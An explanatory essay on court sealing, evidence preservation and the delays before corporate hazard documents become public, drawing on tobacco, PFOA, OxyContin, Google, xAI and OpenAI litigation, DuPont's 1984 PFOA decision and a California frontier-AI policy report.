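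The memo is more likely to become public if the manufacturer asks the judge to rule in its favor without a trial and Keller's lawyers attach the memo to their opposition. The memo is then a court record, and courts presume that the public may see material judges use to decide cases. To keep it sealed, the manufacturer must show "compelling reasons" backed by specific facts, and the judge must weigh those reasons against the public's interest in seeing it.

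The Ninth Circuit applied this test in 2006 in *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu*. *Public wins fight to view court files* (Dooley, 2006) reports that the city paid $650,000 to settle a detective's claim that the Honolulu police had transferred him for reporting misconduct. The *Honolulu Advertiser* newspaper asked for the sealed records. The city argued that releasing them would endanger informants and hinder police work, but it gave too few specifics, and the court ruled for the newspaper. *Public access right trumps parties' secrecy agreement* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2006) quotes the court's complaint that protective orders that parties agree to often "purport to put the entire litigation under lock and key".

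*Kamakana* kept the weaker good-cause test for documents attached to motions that wouldn't decide the case. Suppose Keller's lawyers attach the memo to a motion to compel, to show that the manufacturer must have more files on the rats. Good cause is enough to keep the memo sealed because the judge is only managing discovery. If the public could see every exhibit to such a motion, a lawyer could get around a protective order by starting a minor dispute.

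A case against Chrysler fell between these two situations. Car owners said a faulty electrical part could make their vehicles stall at high speed, and they asked the judge to make Chrysler warn customers while the lawsuit continued. This request wouldn't have ended the case, so the trial judge applied the good-cause test and kept the exhibits sealed. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group*, Owens (2016) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the stricter test applies whenever a motion is "more than tangentially related to the merits of a case". He pointed out that under Chrysler's approach, the public could have a strong claim to a document attached to one motion and almost none to the same document attached to another.

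Judge Sandra Ikuta dissented, arguing that the ruling abandoned the court's own precedents and left companies unable to rely on protective orders. The *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief in Support of Certiorari* repeated her complaint, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The protective order in this case required a separate application to seal anything filed in court, so Chrysler knew that its own confidentiality stamp wasn't enough. That makes the ruling seem less unfair than withdrawing a promise of secrecy would be.

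The Center for Auto Safety, the advocacy group that had asked for the exhibits, did not get them in full. After the appeal, Chrysler filed public versions with limited redactions, according to the trial court's ruling in *Peter Velasco et al v. Chrysler Group LLC*. The judge read all twenty exhibits and let the blacked-out passages stay secret because they contained design details, testing requirements and personal contact information. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *The Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group, LLC* (2018), more than two years after the original lawsuit had ended. The public would probably learn more from Keller's memo, since a judge could black out the solvent's formula and release the part about the rats.

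### How often judges seal safety evidence

The compelling-reasons test helps the public only if judges apply it. Reuters investigated whether they do, and *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News* (Levine and Girion, 2019) describes the method to Congress. Reuters first used machine learning to sort 90 million court actions from 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016. Judges had allowed sealed filings in at least 65 per cent of product liability cases. But courts have good reasons to seal medical records and trade secrets, so this figure alone is weak evidence that they sealed information about hazards.

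Four reporters then spent several months reading the docket entries in 115 of the largest coordinated federal product cases of the previous 20 years, covering nearly 250,000 lawsuits. They used unredacted passages and other public filings to work out what the sealed material was about. They counted a case only if it clearly involved health or safety information, and they recorded whether the judge had given a reason for sealing that information.

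Reuters found such information under seal in 55 of the 115 proceedings, according to the part of its series carried by Claims Journal (2019). The judge gave no explanation in 85 per cent of those 55, or about 47. Judges sealed entire arguments about the strength of the evidence in at least 31 of the 115.

The reporters couldn't read the sealed documents, so they may have misjudged how important some of them were. They probably also missed hazards that no public filing mentioned. The figure for missing explanations is more reliable because it doesn't depend on guessing what the sealed documents contain.

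Reuters also reported that hundreds of thousands of people were killed or seriously injured after judges in a handful of cases allowed evidence to be sealed, but we can't tell from this how many would have been safe if the evidence had been public. The Reuters account of the Remington 700 hunting rifle is more persuasive. From the early 1980s, judges repeatedly sealed evidence that the trigger could misfire, a defect the company had known about since the late 1940s. In 2014 a judge in Missouri refused to seal the documents, and Remington then recalled the rifles. By then, nearly 200 people had died in accidental shootings blamed on the trigger.

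### Who can challenge the secrecy?

Keller's lawyers could ask the judge to release the memo, but she would bear the delay and gain little. Outsiders therefore bring many of the challenges, asking to intervene in the lawsuit only to see its records, as STAT did to unseal Kentucky's OxyContin file.

In a coordinated proceeding, one challenge to sealing can affect thousands of lawsuits. Judge Polster let the companies and local governments in the Ohio opioid litigation file entire complaints under seal. The Washington Post and a West Virginia newspaper appealed, and in June 2019 the Sixth Circuit, an appeals court, ruled that he hadn't given adequate reasons for the sealing. Much more of the record then became public.

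Newspapers need patience and money to get court records unsealed. The Honolulu Advertiser first asked for the detective's records in 2002 and won its appeal in 2006. An outsider also has to suspect that a sealed document is worth pursuing, usually without having seen it.

Regulators can also use records disclosed in lawsuits. In 2016 the federal car safety agency published guidance encouraging judges to let lawyers share safety records with it. The next year it opened an investigation into Goodyear tyres on motor homes, and said this was possible partly because an Arizona judge had released the company's records. The Consumer Product Safety Commission issued similar guidance, but by 2019 the FDA had not.

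Ignoring a protective order is risky. David Egilman, the doctor who later tried to release evidence about OxyContin, gave the New York Times confidential records about Zyprexa, an antipsychotic drug. Its maker, Eli Lilly, threatened to seek criminal sanctions, and in 2007 Egilman agreed to pay the company $100,000. About a year later, Lilly pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.4 billion over its illegal marketing of the drug.

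### Sharing documents between cases

Another injured customer could use the memo without it becoming public if Keller's lawyers passed it on. Some protective orders allow this through a sharing clause, which lets lawyers in similar cases see the documents if they also keep them confidential. In *Biazari v. Capital Safety, Inc. et al*, a plaintiff asked for permission to share with lawyers in three parallel cases so that they wouldn't all have to pay for the same discovery. In Virginia, courts hearing lawsuits over injury or death generally can't use a protective order to stop a lawyer from sharing documents with a lawyer in a related case.

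The Ninth Circuit also favours sharing. In *Columbia Legal Services v. Stemilt AG Services, LLC* (Fletcher, 2025), the trial judge had ordered a legal aid group that had represented farmworkers to get permission before using anything from discovery in "other advocacy". The appeals court threw out that restriction because the judge hadn't identified any harm from using particular documents. It called discovery "presumptively public", which seems to contradict the Supreme Court's view in the *Seattle Times* case. In practice, the phrase means that lawyers may share what they receive unless a judge forbids it, but a stranger still has no right to demand the documents.

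Sharing clauses make later lawsuits cheaper and make it harder for a company to hide a document from one plaintiff after giving it to another. But the public can remain just as uninformed, because every lawyer who receives the document may have to keep it secret.

### Openness laws and the case against them

Some states have tried to limit secrecy about hazards. Since 1990, Texas's Rule 76a has allowed judges to hide documents about public health and safety only if private interests outweigh the risk to the public and no less restrictive order would protect those interests. The rule applies to protective orders as well as sealing, so it could help release Keller's memo even if nobody filed it. In the same year, Florida passed a law forbidding orders that conceal a "public hazard", meaning something that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. Washington and Louisiana followed with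 restrictions, but most such proposals failed.

Congress has never passed an equivalent law, though members introduced versions of a Sunshine in Litigation bill from around 1989 until the late 2010s. The first version would only have let parties give regulators health and safety evidence despite a protective order, but business groups still opposed it.

The law professor Arthur Miller gave opponents of limits on protective orders their main arguments in a 1991 article. He argued that people and companies don't give up their privacy because someone sues them, and that discovery forces them to reveal much that turns out not to matter. Publishing a trade secret can destroy its value. A company that trusts the protective order also has less reason to fight over every document. Miller didn't want judges to approve these orders automatically, but he thought they should keep their discretion, and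 he said no data showed that secrecy hid hazards.

Miller's privacy and trade-secret arguments justify blacking out a patient's name or a solvent's formula, but not hiding the liver damage. Reformers have generally accepted protection for private information and trade secrets. Miller's argument about document production is harder to answer. If the manufacturer expected every document to become public, it might contest each request, and Keller could wait much longer for the memo or run out of money before getting it.

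There is little good evidence about how openness laws have affected litigation. Opponents of the Texas rule predicted slower cases and fewer settlements, and one warned that legitimate businesses would leave the state. Texas still has many businesses, but that doesn't show whether cases there got slower. It is also unclear how much information the laws make public. Engstrom and colleagues note that Louisiana's law is weaker than it looks. The Texas and Florida laws had been in force for more than a decade when West Virginia sued Purdue, yet the evidence about OxyContin's dosing reached the public through a leak. Companies can often move a lawsuit from state to federal court, where judges generally apply Rule 26(c) instead of the state's rule.

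Evidence about how judges use secrecy is much better now than it was in 1991. Miller told Reuters in 2019 that its analysis helped fill the gap he had described and suggested that judges weren't protecting the public interest.

The law on court secrecy hasn't changed much yet. In 2022 a California bill would have created a presumption against court orders that hide information about defective products or environmental hazards. It passed the state Senate but died in the Assembly. A bill introduced that year in Washington, D.C. got no further than a hearing in January 2023. ELS Blog's *Court-Sealed Documents* (2026) describes a new study, by Nora Freeman Engstrom and colleagues, of sealing in more than two million federal civil cases. The blog quotes their description of sealing law as "famously strict, at least on paper", and says their data cast doubt on how strictly judges apply it.

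## What happens when documents are destroyed or never written?

A sealed document still exists, and a later judge can release it. If the paint-stripper manufacturer had deleted its toxicologist's 2009 memo about liver damage, no newspaper could get it unsealed and no later plaintiff could obtain it.

Whether the deletion was wrong depends mostly on when it happened. Most large companies have a retention policy, which sets how long to keep each kind of record before deleting it. If the company deleted the memo in 2014 under a five-year rule, when nobody there had reason to expect a lawsuit over the solvent, it probably did nothing unlawful. If someone deleted it after Ruth Keller's lawyer threatened to sue, that is spoliation, which means destroying or failing to preserve evidence that a party has a duty to keep.

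The company might also have noticed early hints of liver damage and decided not to run the rat study, or asked the toxicologist to report by phone. The rules on preserving evidence apply only to records that exist, so they don't cover either choice.

### When the duty begins

A company can have a duty to preserve evidence before anyone sues. In US federal courts, the duty arises when a party has notice that evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it might be relevant to a future case. Lawyers on opposite sides accept this wording. OpenAI (2026) quoted it against Elon Musk's company xAI in February, and News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers including the New York Times, quoted it against OpenAI in July.

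They argue instead about when the duty to preserve evidence began. A letter from Keller's lawyer would clearly start it, twenty reports of liver disease might, and one angry call to the customer helpline probably wouldn't. Keller has the same duty, and since she knows before the manufacturer does that she plans to sue, she should keep her old cans of paint stripper.

The company then needs a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter. Its lawyers must find out who has relevant records, tell those people what to keep, have the IT department switch off automatic deletion, and check that people comply. In 1999 Judge Gladys Kessler ordered the tobacco companies in the federal racketeering case to preserve their documents. Philip Morris went on deleting emails more than 60 days old for at least two years, and eleven senior employees didn't follow the company's own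 instructions to keep relevant emails. In 2004 Kessler fined the company $2.75 million, or $250,000 for each of the eleven, and barred it from calling them as witnesses.

### Removing reports and shredding between lawsuits

In 1969, Murray Senkus, research director at R.J. Reynolds, wrote to the legal department that if defending lawsuits required it, "we will promptly remove all such reports from our files." Minnesota's lawyers later showed jurors the letter. It shows that Senkus was willing to remove research, but the Associated Press noted that no evidence presented that day suggested anyone had done so.

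Senkus also described quieter methods. The company already invalidated about 15 reports a year for errors and other faults, and he suggested citing "misinterpretation of data" to invalidate more, or having the scientists rewrite the objectionable parts. A rewritten report would be harder to detect than a missing one because it would leave no gap in the file. The industry's lawyer, David Bernick, replied that the jurors were looking at documents the companies had preserved. That is a good answer about those documents, but it doesn't show whether others are missing.

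An Australian court made a much more direct finding. Rolah McCabe, a Melbourne woman with lung cancer, sued British American Tobacco's Australian company in 2001. Justice Geoffrey Eames found that the company had destroyed thousands of documents, many of them in 1998, after an earlier smoker's lawsuit ended. In his view, the company had used its retention policy to keep evidence from future plaintiffs, and McCabe could no longer get a fair trial. In March 2002 he struck out the company's defence. The jury then had to decide only the damages, and it awarded McCabe A$700,000.

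McCabe died that October. In December the Victorian Court of Appeal overturned the judgment and ordered a new trial. It rejected Eames's main findings about the company's purpose. It also held that a court can sanction a company for destroying documents before a lawsuit begins only if the destruction amounts to contempt of court or an attempt to pervert the course of justice. This test gave companies much more freedom than the American rule does, since a cigarette maker could shred documents between cases even when it was nearly certain that more smokers would sue.

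Frederick Gulson, a former in-house lawyer at the Australian company, later testified in the American racketeering case that the policy's real purpose was to get rid of damaging documents. In 2006, Victoria made it a crime to destroy a document to keep it out of a legal case, even one that hasn't started, if the document is reasonably likely to be needed as evidence. A companion law let civil judges correct the unfairness that missing documents cause.

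### Arthur Andersen

The best-known American case about a document retention policy is the criminal prosecution of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in late 2001. That October, as the Securities and Exchange Commission began to ask about Enron's accounts, Andersen's managers reminded staff to follow the firm's retention policy. Staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents and stopped only after the commission sent a subpoena in November. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002.

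In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the firm's conviction. The trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm's managers knew they were doing wrong, or that they had any particular official proceeding in mind. The Court observed that document retention policies exist partly to keep information from others, including the government, and "are common in business". By then the firm had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

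The ruling gives companies limited protection because it interpreted only one criminal statute. A civil judge can still penalise a company for losing evidence without finding a crime. Congress had also passed a broader law in 2002, after the Enron shredding, which makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that the person only expects.

### One deleted thread under Rule 37(e)

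Federal courts used to disagree about how to treat lost emails. Some let juries assume the emails would have hurt the company's case even if the company had only been careless, and companies complained that this made them keep everything. Since December 2015, an amended Rule 37(e) has set one standard for lost electronic information. Judges still apply older case law to lost paper documents.

Suppose that on 1 March 2025 the manufacturer's toxicologist and a product manager discuss the rats in a chat app that deletes messages after 90 days. Keller's lawyer writes to the company on 1 April. Nobody turns off the automatic deletion, so the messages disappear on 30 May.

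The judge first has to decide whether the company should have kept the thread. It should have, because the letter arrived two months before the deletion. If the letter had come in June, and the company had no earlier reason to expect a lawsuit, Keller would have no claim under the rule.

The rule also applies only if the company failed to take "reasonable steps" to preserve the thread, and here it did nothing. The rule doesn't require perfection, so if the company had promptly switched off the deletion and then lost the thread in a server fire, it would probably have done enough. If the manager had copied the messages into an email, the judge would order the company to produce the email, because the rule covers only information that can't be restored or replaced.

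If the thread can't be recovered, the judge considers whether its loss hurts Keller's case, which the rule calls prejudice. The harm may be small if she has the rat study and both employees remember the conversation. But if both testify that they can't recall it, she has lost her best evidence of what they knew. The judge can then order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, the judge might make the company pay her costs and let her lawyer tell the jury about the deletion.

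The harshest penalties require a finding that the company acted with "intent to deprive" Keller of the messages in the lawsuit, and even gross carelessness isn't enough. If the manager had answered the litigation hold with "leave the timer on, I don't want her lawyers reading this", the judge could tell the jurors to presume that the thread was bad for the company, or enter judgment for Keller without a trial. Under a Texas federal court's ruling, she wouldn't also have to prove prejudice, and under a 2025 appeals ruling that the publishers cite against OpenAI, she would only have to show that intent was more likely than not.

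Few managers would write such a reply, so judges usually have to infer intent from circumstances, such as how many warnings the company ignored and whether it kept the messages that helped its case.

### Google's 24-hour chats

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google in 2020 over its control of Android apps. Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. Google told employees under a litigation hold to turn it on when they discussed relevant subjects, and argued that this was a reasonable step. But it let each employee decide what was relevant, and many never changed the setting.

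In March 2023 Judge James Donato ruled that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them from being used in the litigation. He made Google pay some of the plaintiffs' legal costs. At the trial that December, he told jurors that they could, but didn't have to, infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. We can't tell how much the missing chats influenced the jurors, who also saw many documents that Google had kept.

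Other judges have been more lenient about the same practice. Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the US government's case about Google's search engine, criticised the deletions in 2024 but imposed no penalty, because he had ruled against Google on the main question anyway.

In 2008, while facing antitrust scrutiny, Google sent employees a memo that made chats "off the record" by default and urged them to be careful about what they wrote. A default like this is lawful when a company has no duty to preserve its chats, and most casual chat is useless as evidence. But the default is much harder to defend once a company is under investigation or being sued almost continuously.

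### OpenAI accuses xAI

In August 2025, Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that their deal to build ChatGPT into iPhones broke antitrust law. In February 2026, OpenAI accused X and xAI of systematically destroying evidence. OpenAI's main witness is xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025 and now works at OpenAI.

In a sworn statement, he calls disappearing messages "the default way to communicate within the company". He says he discussed business with Musk only on Signal and XChat, two apps that can delete messages automatically, and that Musk set their messages to delete within a week. He says executives chose shorter deletion times for more sensitive subjects. He doesn't recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI was already suing OpenAI in another case.

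OpenAI had asked xAI to admit that its executives used such apps to discuss matters relevant to the lawsuit. xAI objected that the question was irrelevant, then denied it, saying it wasn't currently aware of any such messages. This is a poor answer, because xAI might be unaware of the messages only because the apps had deleted them.

OpenAI has stronger evidence of what xAI's executives did than of why they did it. The witness can describe his own messages first-hand, but he inferred Musk's motive and now works for OpenAI. OpenAI also claims that the duty to preserve began in June 2024, when Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies, but that wasn't a threat to sue. The claim is stronger for the months just before the lawsuit, because a plaintiff preparing a case can hardly deny that it expected litigation.

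OpenAI asked the judge to ban business use of the apps, appoint a neutral investigator, and consider heavier penalties afterwards. *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reported that the Musk companies had settled with Apple by mid-September while their case against OpenAI continued.

### Publishers accuse OpenAI

OpenAI faces a similar accusation in New York, where news publishers are suing it for copyright infringement. The publishers want ChatGPT's logs because these could show how often it reproduced their articles. The New York Times sued in December 2023 and wrote to OpenAI a month later about preserving ChatGPT's output.

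Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order "wholesale preservation", as she recalled in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.* (2025). She asked instead whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. In May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to keep, from then on, all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that users own their conversations and that the order would force it to break its promises to them. The objection is serious because nearly all those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Keller's manufacturer does not have this problem with a toxicologist's chats.

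In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that after the Times sued, OpenAI destroyed billions of ChatGPT conversations and nearly all the logs from its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. They also say OpenAI made tens of billions of other conversations unsearchable by compressing them, and kept deleting logs after Wang's order. When the two sides later agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations, OpenAI had to replace more than a million because of the deletions. *OpenAI tried to thwart evidence collection in US suits, per unsealed claims* (Whitford, 2026) reports that claims unsealed in January also accuse the company of adding filters to stop the publishers from collecting evidence through ChatGPT itself.

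OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the publishers were trying to invade users' privacy, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its August response, OpenAI said the publishers wanted an "end run around proving their case" and that it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

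The complaint about compressed logs looks weak under Rule 37(e), because OpenAI can decompress them, as it did to make the sample. The deletions after May 2025 are more serious. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said an issue remained about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied, "given how explicit" her order was. That remark isn't a finding, and Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March she put off deciding an earlier sanctions request.

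To prove intent, the publishers rely on OpenAI's repeated statements that it had no practical way to search the logs for their articles. They say an employee's testimony in April 2026 showed that OpenAI had already done such searches. Most of that testimony is blacked out in the public version of their motion, so outsiders can't judge whether those searches were close to what the publishers had requested. The publishers want Wang to treat ChatGPT's large-scale reproduction of their work as established, so that they would not have to prove one of the main facts in dispute.

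### Does fear of discovery discourage safety research?

A company can avoid all these disputes by never creating the record. In a 1970 letter quoted by Ciresi and colleagues, the tobacco lawyer David Hardy warned that such records could affect a jury's mood and also show the "willfulness or recklessness" that justifies punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish. A company that hasn't studied a hazard is less likely to have to pay them.

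The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in 1997 that American law rewards this ignorance. Someone like Keller must prove that the solvent can damage the liver, and if nobody has tested it she will probably lose. In 2012 the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell concluded from a mathematical model that forcing companies to disclose what they know helps consumers once the information exists, but can reduce how much companies choose to find out. Under such a rule, companies can no longer stay silent about bad results.

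Liability for failing to test, by contrast, gives companies a reason to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they must test their products. Under that rule, Keller's manufacturer couldn't defend itself by saying it never tested. But she would still have to show that a proper test would have revealed the liver damage, which is hard to do without running one, and some states don't recognise failure to test as a separate claim. A company that doesn't test also risks selling a harmful product for longer and facing many more injured customers.

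Documents from earlier cases show that legal fears shaped some research. Lawyers for Meta edited its researchers' slides, and tobacco companies routed research through their lawyers. But these examples can't show how common the problem is, because a study that nobody dared to propose leaves no record. They are also better evidence that companies changed what employees wrote than that companies did less research. Merck, DuPont and Meta all produced damaging findings in years when they could easily have foreseen lawsuits.

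The closest thing to a proper test of whether fear of disclosure stops companies from investigating themselves comes from environmental audits, in which companies check whether their own plants break pollution laws. During the 1990s, many US states made these audits privileged or reduced the penalties for violations that companies reported themselves. In 1998, the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed industrial plants and found no clear sign that these laws had led to more auditing, which suggests that fear of disclosure hadn't been stopping many companies. However, federal regulators didn't recognise the state privileges, so companies may not have trusted those protections. Checking a factory's permits is also very different from investigating whether a product causes disease.

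If the fear does deter research, a privilege for honest safety studies, like the one Imwinkelried and McCall proposed after the Minnesota case, might encourage more of it, but it would also keep some results from people like Keller. A legal requirement to run specified tests and give a regulator the results would avoid that trade-off for those tests, since the company could no longer protect itself by skipping them. It would not cover hazards that the regulator hadn't thought to include.

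## How long does exposure through litigation take?

In 1953 a scientist at R.J. Reynolds wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The public couldn't read most of the tobacco companies' files until 1998. That gap of 45 years is an exposure lag, the time between a company's first documented internal knowledge of a hazard and public release of the document showing it. The lag has four parts:

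- from the company's knowledge to an injury that outsiders can see
- from the visible injury to a lawsuit
- from the lawsuit to production of the documents
- from production to publication

The dates below are approximate. The last column shows how the lag changes if the count starts from a different document or event.

| | Earliest document | Visible injury | Lawsuit | Production | Publication | Lag | Lag from another starting point |
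|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1953: survey of cancer research | Early 1950s | 1954 | 1994–98 | 1998 | 45 years | 35 years, from the 1963 memo calling nicotine addictive |
| PFOA (DuPont) | 1961: enlarged livers in rats | Mid-1990s | 1999 | By March 2001 | 2001 | 40 years | 17 years, from finding PFOA in drinking water in 1984 |
| Vioxx | July 2000: memo on three heart attacks | November 2000 | By 2004 | By November 2005 | November 2005 | 5 years | 7 years, from the 2001 analysis of deaths (published in 2008) |
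| OxyContin | 1996: message about abuse of MS Contin | 2000 | 2001 | By 2004 | 2018 | 22 years | About 19 years, from the 1999 reports of people snorting OxyContin |
| Roundup | 1999: Parry's concern about genetic damage | 2015 | 2015 | By March 2017 | 2017 | 18 years | None, if only an established hazard counts |
| Meta | 2020: Project Mercury | 2021 | 2022 | By November 2025 | November 2025 | 5 years | 3 years, from the 2023 figures on harmful content (made public in 2026) |

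Some of the publication dates are debatable. The Williams leak made some tobacco documents public four years before the Minnesota files opened. The PFOA date, 2001, is when Robert Bilott sent DuPont's documents to the EPA. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales 2026), a study of DuPont, dates the first serious news coverage to 2003. The Meta date, November 2025, is when a brief describing Project Mercury became public, though the documents it quoted were still secret.

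The choice of first document matters even more. DuPont learned from a 1961 rat study that PFOA could harm animals, but it didn't know until 1984 that its neighbours were drinking it. Counting from 1984 cuts the lag from 40 years to 17. Purdue's earliest records concern a different drug. Scientists still disagree about whether the glyphosate in Roundup causes cancer, so Monsanto may have had no hazard to know about. A plaintiff's lawyer will prefer the earliest date and a company the latest. The later dates are usually fairer for judging blame, because by then the company had evidence about its own product and the people exposed to it.

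### Where the time went

Smokers' injuries were visible from the start, and they sued almost at once. But forty years passed after the first lawsuit before a plaintiff with enough money and persistence, the state of Minnesota, made the cigarette companies hand over most of their files. Minnesota did so less than four years after it sued.

PFOA followed nearly the opposite pattern. More than thirty years passed before a farmer noticed his cattle dying, but DuPont's documents reached the EPA less than two years after he sued. Roundup's first interval was also its longest, at about 16 of the 18 years, if the 2015 IARC classification counts as the moment injury became visible.

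For OxyContin, the longest delay came after Purdue handed over its records. Lawyers had many of them by 2004, but most of those stayed secret for at least another 12 years. For Vioxx, up to four of the five years fell between the publication of the clinical trial and the lawsuits. For Meta, about three of the five years fell between the start of the coordinated federal proceeding and the publication of the Project Mercury documents, but the public record doesn't show when Meta handed them over.

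A reform that shortens one interval may therefore not shorten another. Stricter limits on sealing could have exposed Purdue's records years earlier, but they would hardly have helped people drinking water contaminated with PFOA, who didn't know they had grounds to sue.

### Why there is no typical lag

The six lags average 22.5 years, but that figure is very weak evidence about corporate hazards in general. The table can't include hazards that companies are still hiding, because they have no publication date. Some of those lags may already be longer than tobacco's.

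The fame of these cases probably biases the table the other way, toward long delays. People remember them partly because the companies kept quiet for so long. A company that reported a problem promptly, or lost a routine lawsuit two years after discovering it, attracts much less attention. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger.

The lags in the table also fall from 45 years for tobacco to five for Meta, partly because research that Meta did in 2020 can't yet have a lag of more than six years. Another Meta study from 2020 could still be published in 2050, with a lag of 30 years. Vioxx is better evidence that exposure can be quick, since Merck's memo could have stayed secret until now.

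The famous cases show only part of what companies have concealed. In 1991, the EPA let chemical companies report risks late without facing the full penalties. Shapira and Zingales note that the agency received about 11,000 reports, roughly four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Many may have concerned minor risks, but companies had clearly been withholding a great deal from the agency.

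### What a delay is worth to a company

A company that will pay for a hazard in thirty years can invest the money in the meantime, so the payment costs less today. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Ruth Keller's paint-stripper manufacturer faces a possible $1 billion liability, estimates a 60 per cent chance that a court will ever impose it, and can earn 7 per cent a year on its money. The expected payment is $600 million.

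- If the payment comes after five years, it is worth $600 million ÷ 1.07⁵, or about $428 million today.
- If it comes after 30 years, it is worth $600 million ÷ 1.07³⁰, or about $79 million today.

If switching to a safer solvent would cost $200 million, the manufacturer saves money by switching in the first case but not in the second. Even if the penalty in the second case were certain, switching would still cost more, because $1 billion paid in 30 years is worth only about $131 million today.

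The illustration unrealistically holds the liability fixed. More people will fall ill if the manufacturer keeps selling the solvent, and inflation will raise jury awards. A liability that grew by 7 per cent a year would cancel the benefit of waiting.

Courts can also reduce that benefit by adding interest for the years before judgment. Shapira and Zingales say most courts award only simple interest, if they award any. At 7 per cent over 30 years, simple interest adds $2.1 billion to a $1 billion debt, while compound interest adds about $6.6 billion.

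### DuPont's choice in 1984

Shapira and Zingales applied this kind of calculation to a real decision. They used thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits, along with interviews and news coverage, to reconstruct what DuPont's managers knew in May 1984. By then, employees had quietly collected tap water near the West Virginia plant, and tests had found PFOA in it. The heads of nine business units met with the chief toxicologist and other staff to decide what to do.

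DuPont could stop using PFOA, keep using it but install equipment to cut emissions, or carry on as before. The business managers understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The company carried on and more than doubled production.

A memo about the meeting gave estimates of the profit at stake and the cost of an incinerator. Shapira and Zingales combined these with later information and converted everything to its value in 1984:

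- Profits from using PFOA until 2013 were worth about $1.1 billion.
- The incinerator would have cost $18.8 million, including $1 million a year to run it.
- Six diseases among 70,000 people living nearby cost at least $369 million.
- The fines and settlements that DuPont eventually paid were worth about $100 million.

For society, the incinerator was well worth the cost. The health estimate is rough, partly because it assumes that PFOA doubled the risk of kidney cancer across the whole area. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the harm would have cost nearly twice as much as the incinerator.

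Whether an incinerator was worth buying for DuPont's shareholders depended on the chance of the company getting caught. Spending $18.8 million on one to avoid a $100 million penalty made sense only if that chance was above about 19 per cent. If managers thought it was lower, polluting could have looked profitable even if they had correctly guessed the size of the penalty. The incinerator might have been a worse deal than this suggests, because it couldn't have removed DuPont's liability for the PFOA the company had been releasing since 1951.

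Shapira and Zingales wrongly say that a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984. At their discount rate of 9.8 per cent, the correct figure is about $46 million. The $100 million is the combined 1984 value of payments made between 1997 and 2017. About two-thirds of it comes from the 2005 settlements, although DuPont's 2017 payment was larger. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if every payment had come ten years sooner, the total would have been worth $255 million and the break-even chance would have fallen to 7.4 per cent. For payments twenty years sooner, they give $746 million, but the same method yields about $649 million. Neither error affects the 19 per cent result.

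### Did DuPont expect to get away with it?

Shapira and Zingales think the managers must have put the chance of getting caught below 19 per cent, because DuPont's punishment depended on four unlikely events. The farmer's lawyer was a specialist who normally defended chemical companies. One of DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails that stayed on the company's servers. West Virginia had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for blood tests and interviews, which made a large health study possible. If each event had an even chance, the chance of all four happening would be about 6 per cent.

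This argument understates the risk because it estimates the odds of only one route to punishment. There were others. In 1999, for example, a 3M scientist sent the EPA his resignation letter about a related chemical. The four events also weren't fully independent, since the same lawyer was behind more than one of them. Still, the EPA and the neighbours knew so little about PFOA that a manager in 1984 could reasonably have thought the risk was small.

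It is harder to show that the managers reasoned this way. The memo recorded a "consensus" that PFOA was not a health hazard at low long-term exposure. Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out important findings, which suggests that some of those present didn't have the full evidence. They also rely on a description of PFOA as the company's "number one legal issue", but date it to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. Their calculation shows that polluting could have been profitable, but not that DuPont polluted because someone had made that calculation.

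Later records show delay more clearly. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for funding to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". In 1994 the company numbered the copies of a PFOA memo and had recipients return them for shredding. Both steps made it likely that plaintiffs would sue later and find less evidence.

### California's reading of the tobacco case

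Long delays are one argument for making companies disclose risks before anyone sues. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the history of tobacco to make this argument in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. They say that cigarette makers hid their own research and spread doubt about other people's, which left smokers poorly informed, delayed regulation and led to expensive lawsuits that openness could have avoided. They conclude that AI developers should publish more about their testing and safety practices, and that independent experts should check what they publish.

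The tobacco history supports the checking more than the publishing. As Bommasani and colleagues themselves explain, strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the surgeon general endorsed it in 1964. Publishing the R.J. Reynolds survey in 1953 would have told doctors little they couldn't read in journals. The main effect would have been to make it harder for the companies to insist that nothing was proved. Publishing the 1963 memo on nicotine would have revealed more. But Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that a duty to disclose might have led the companies to do less research.

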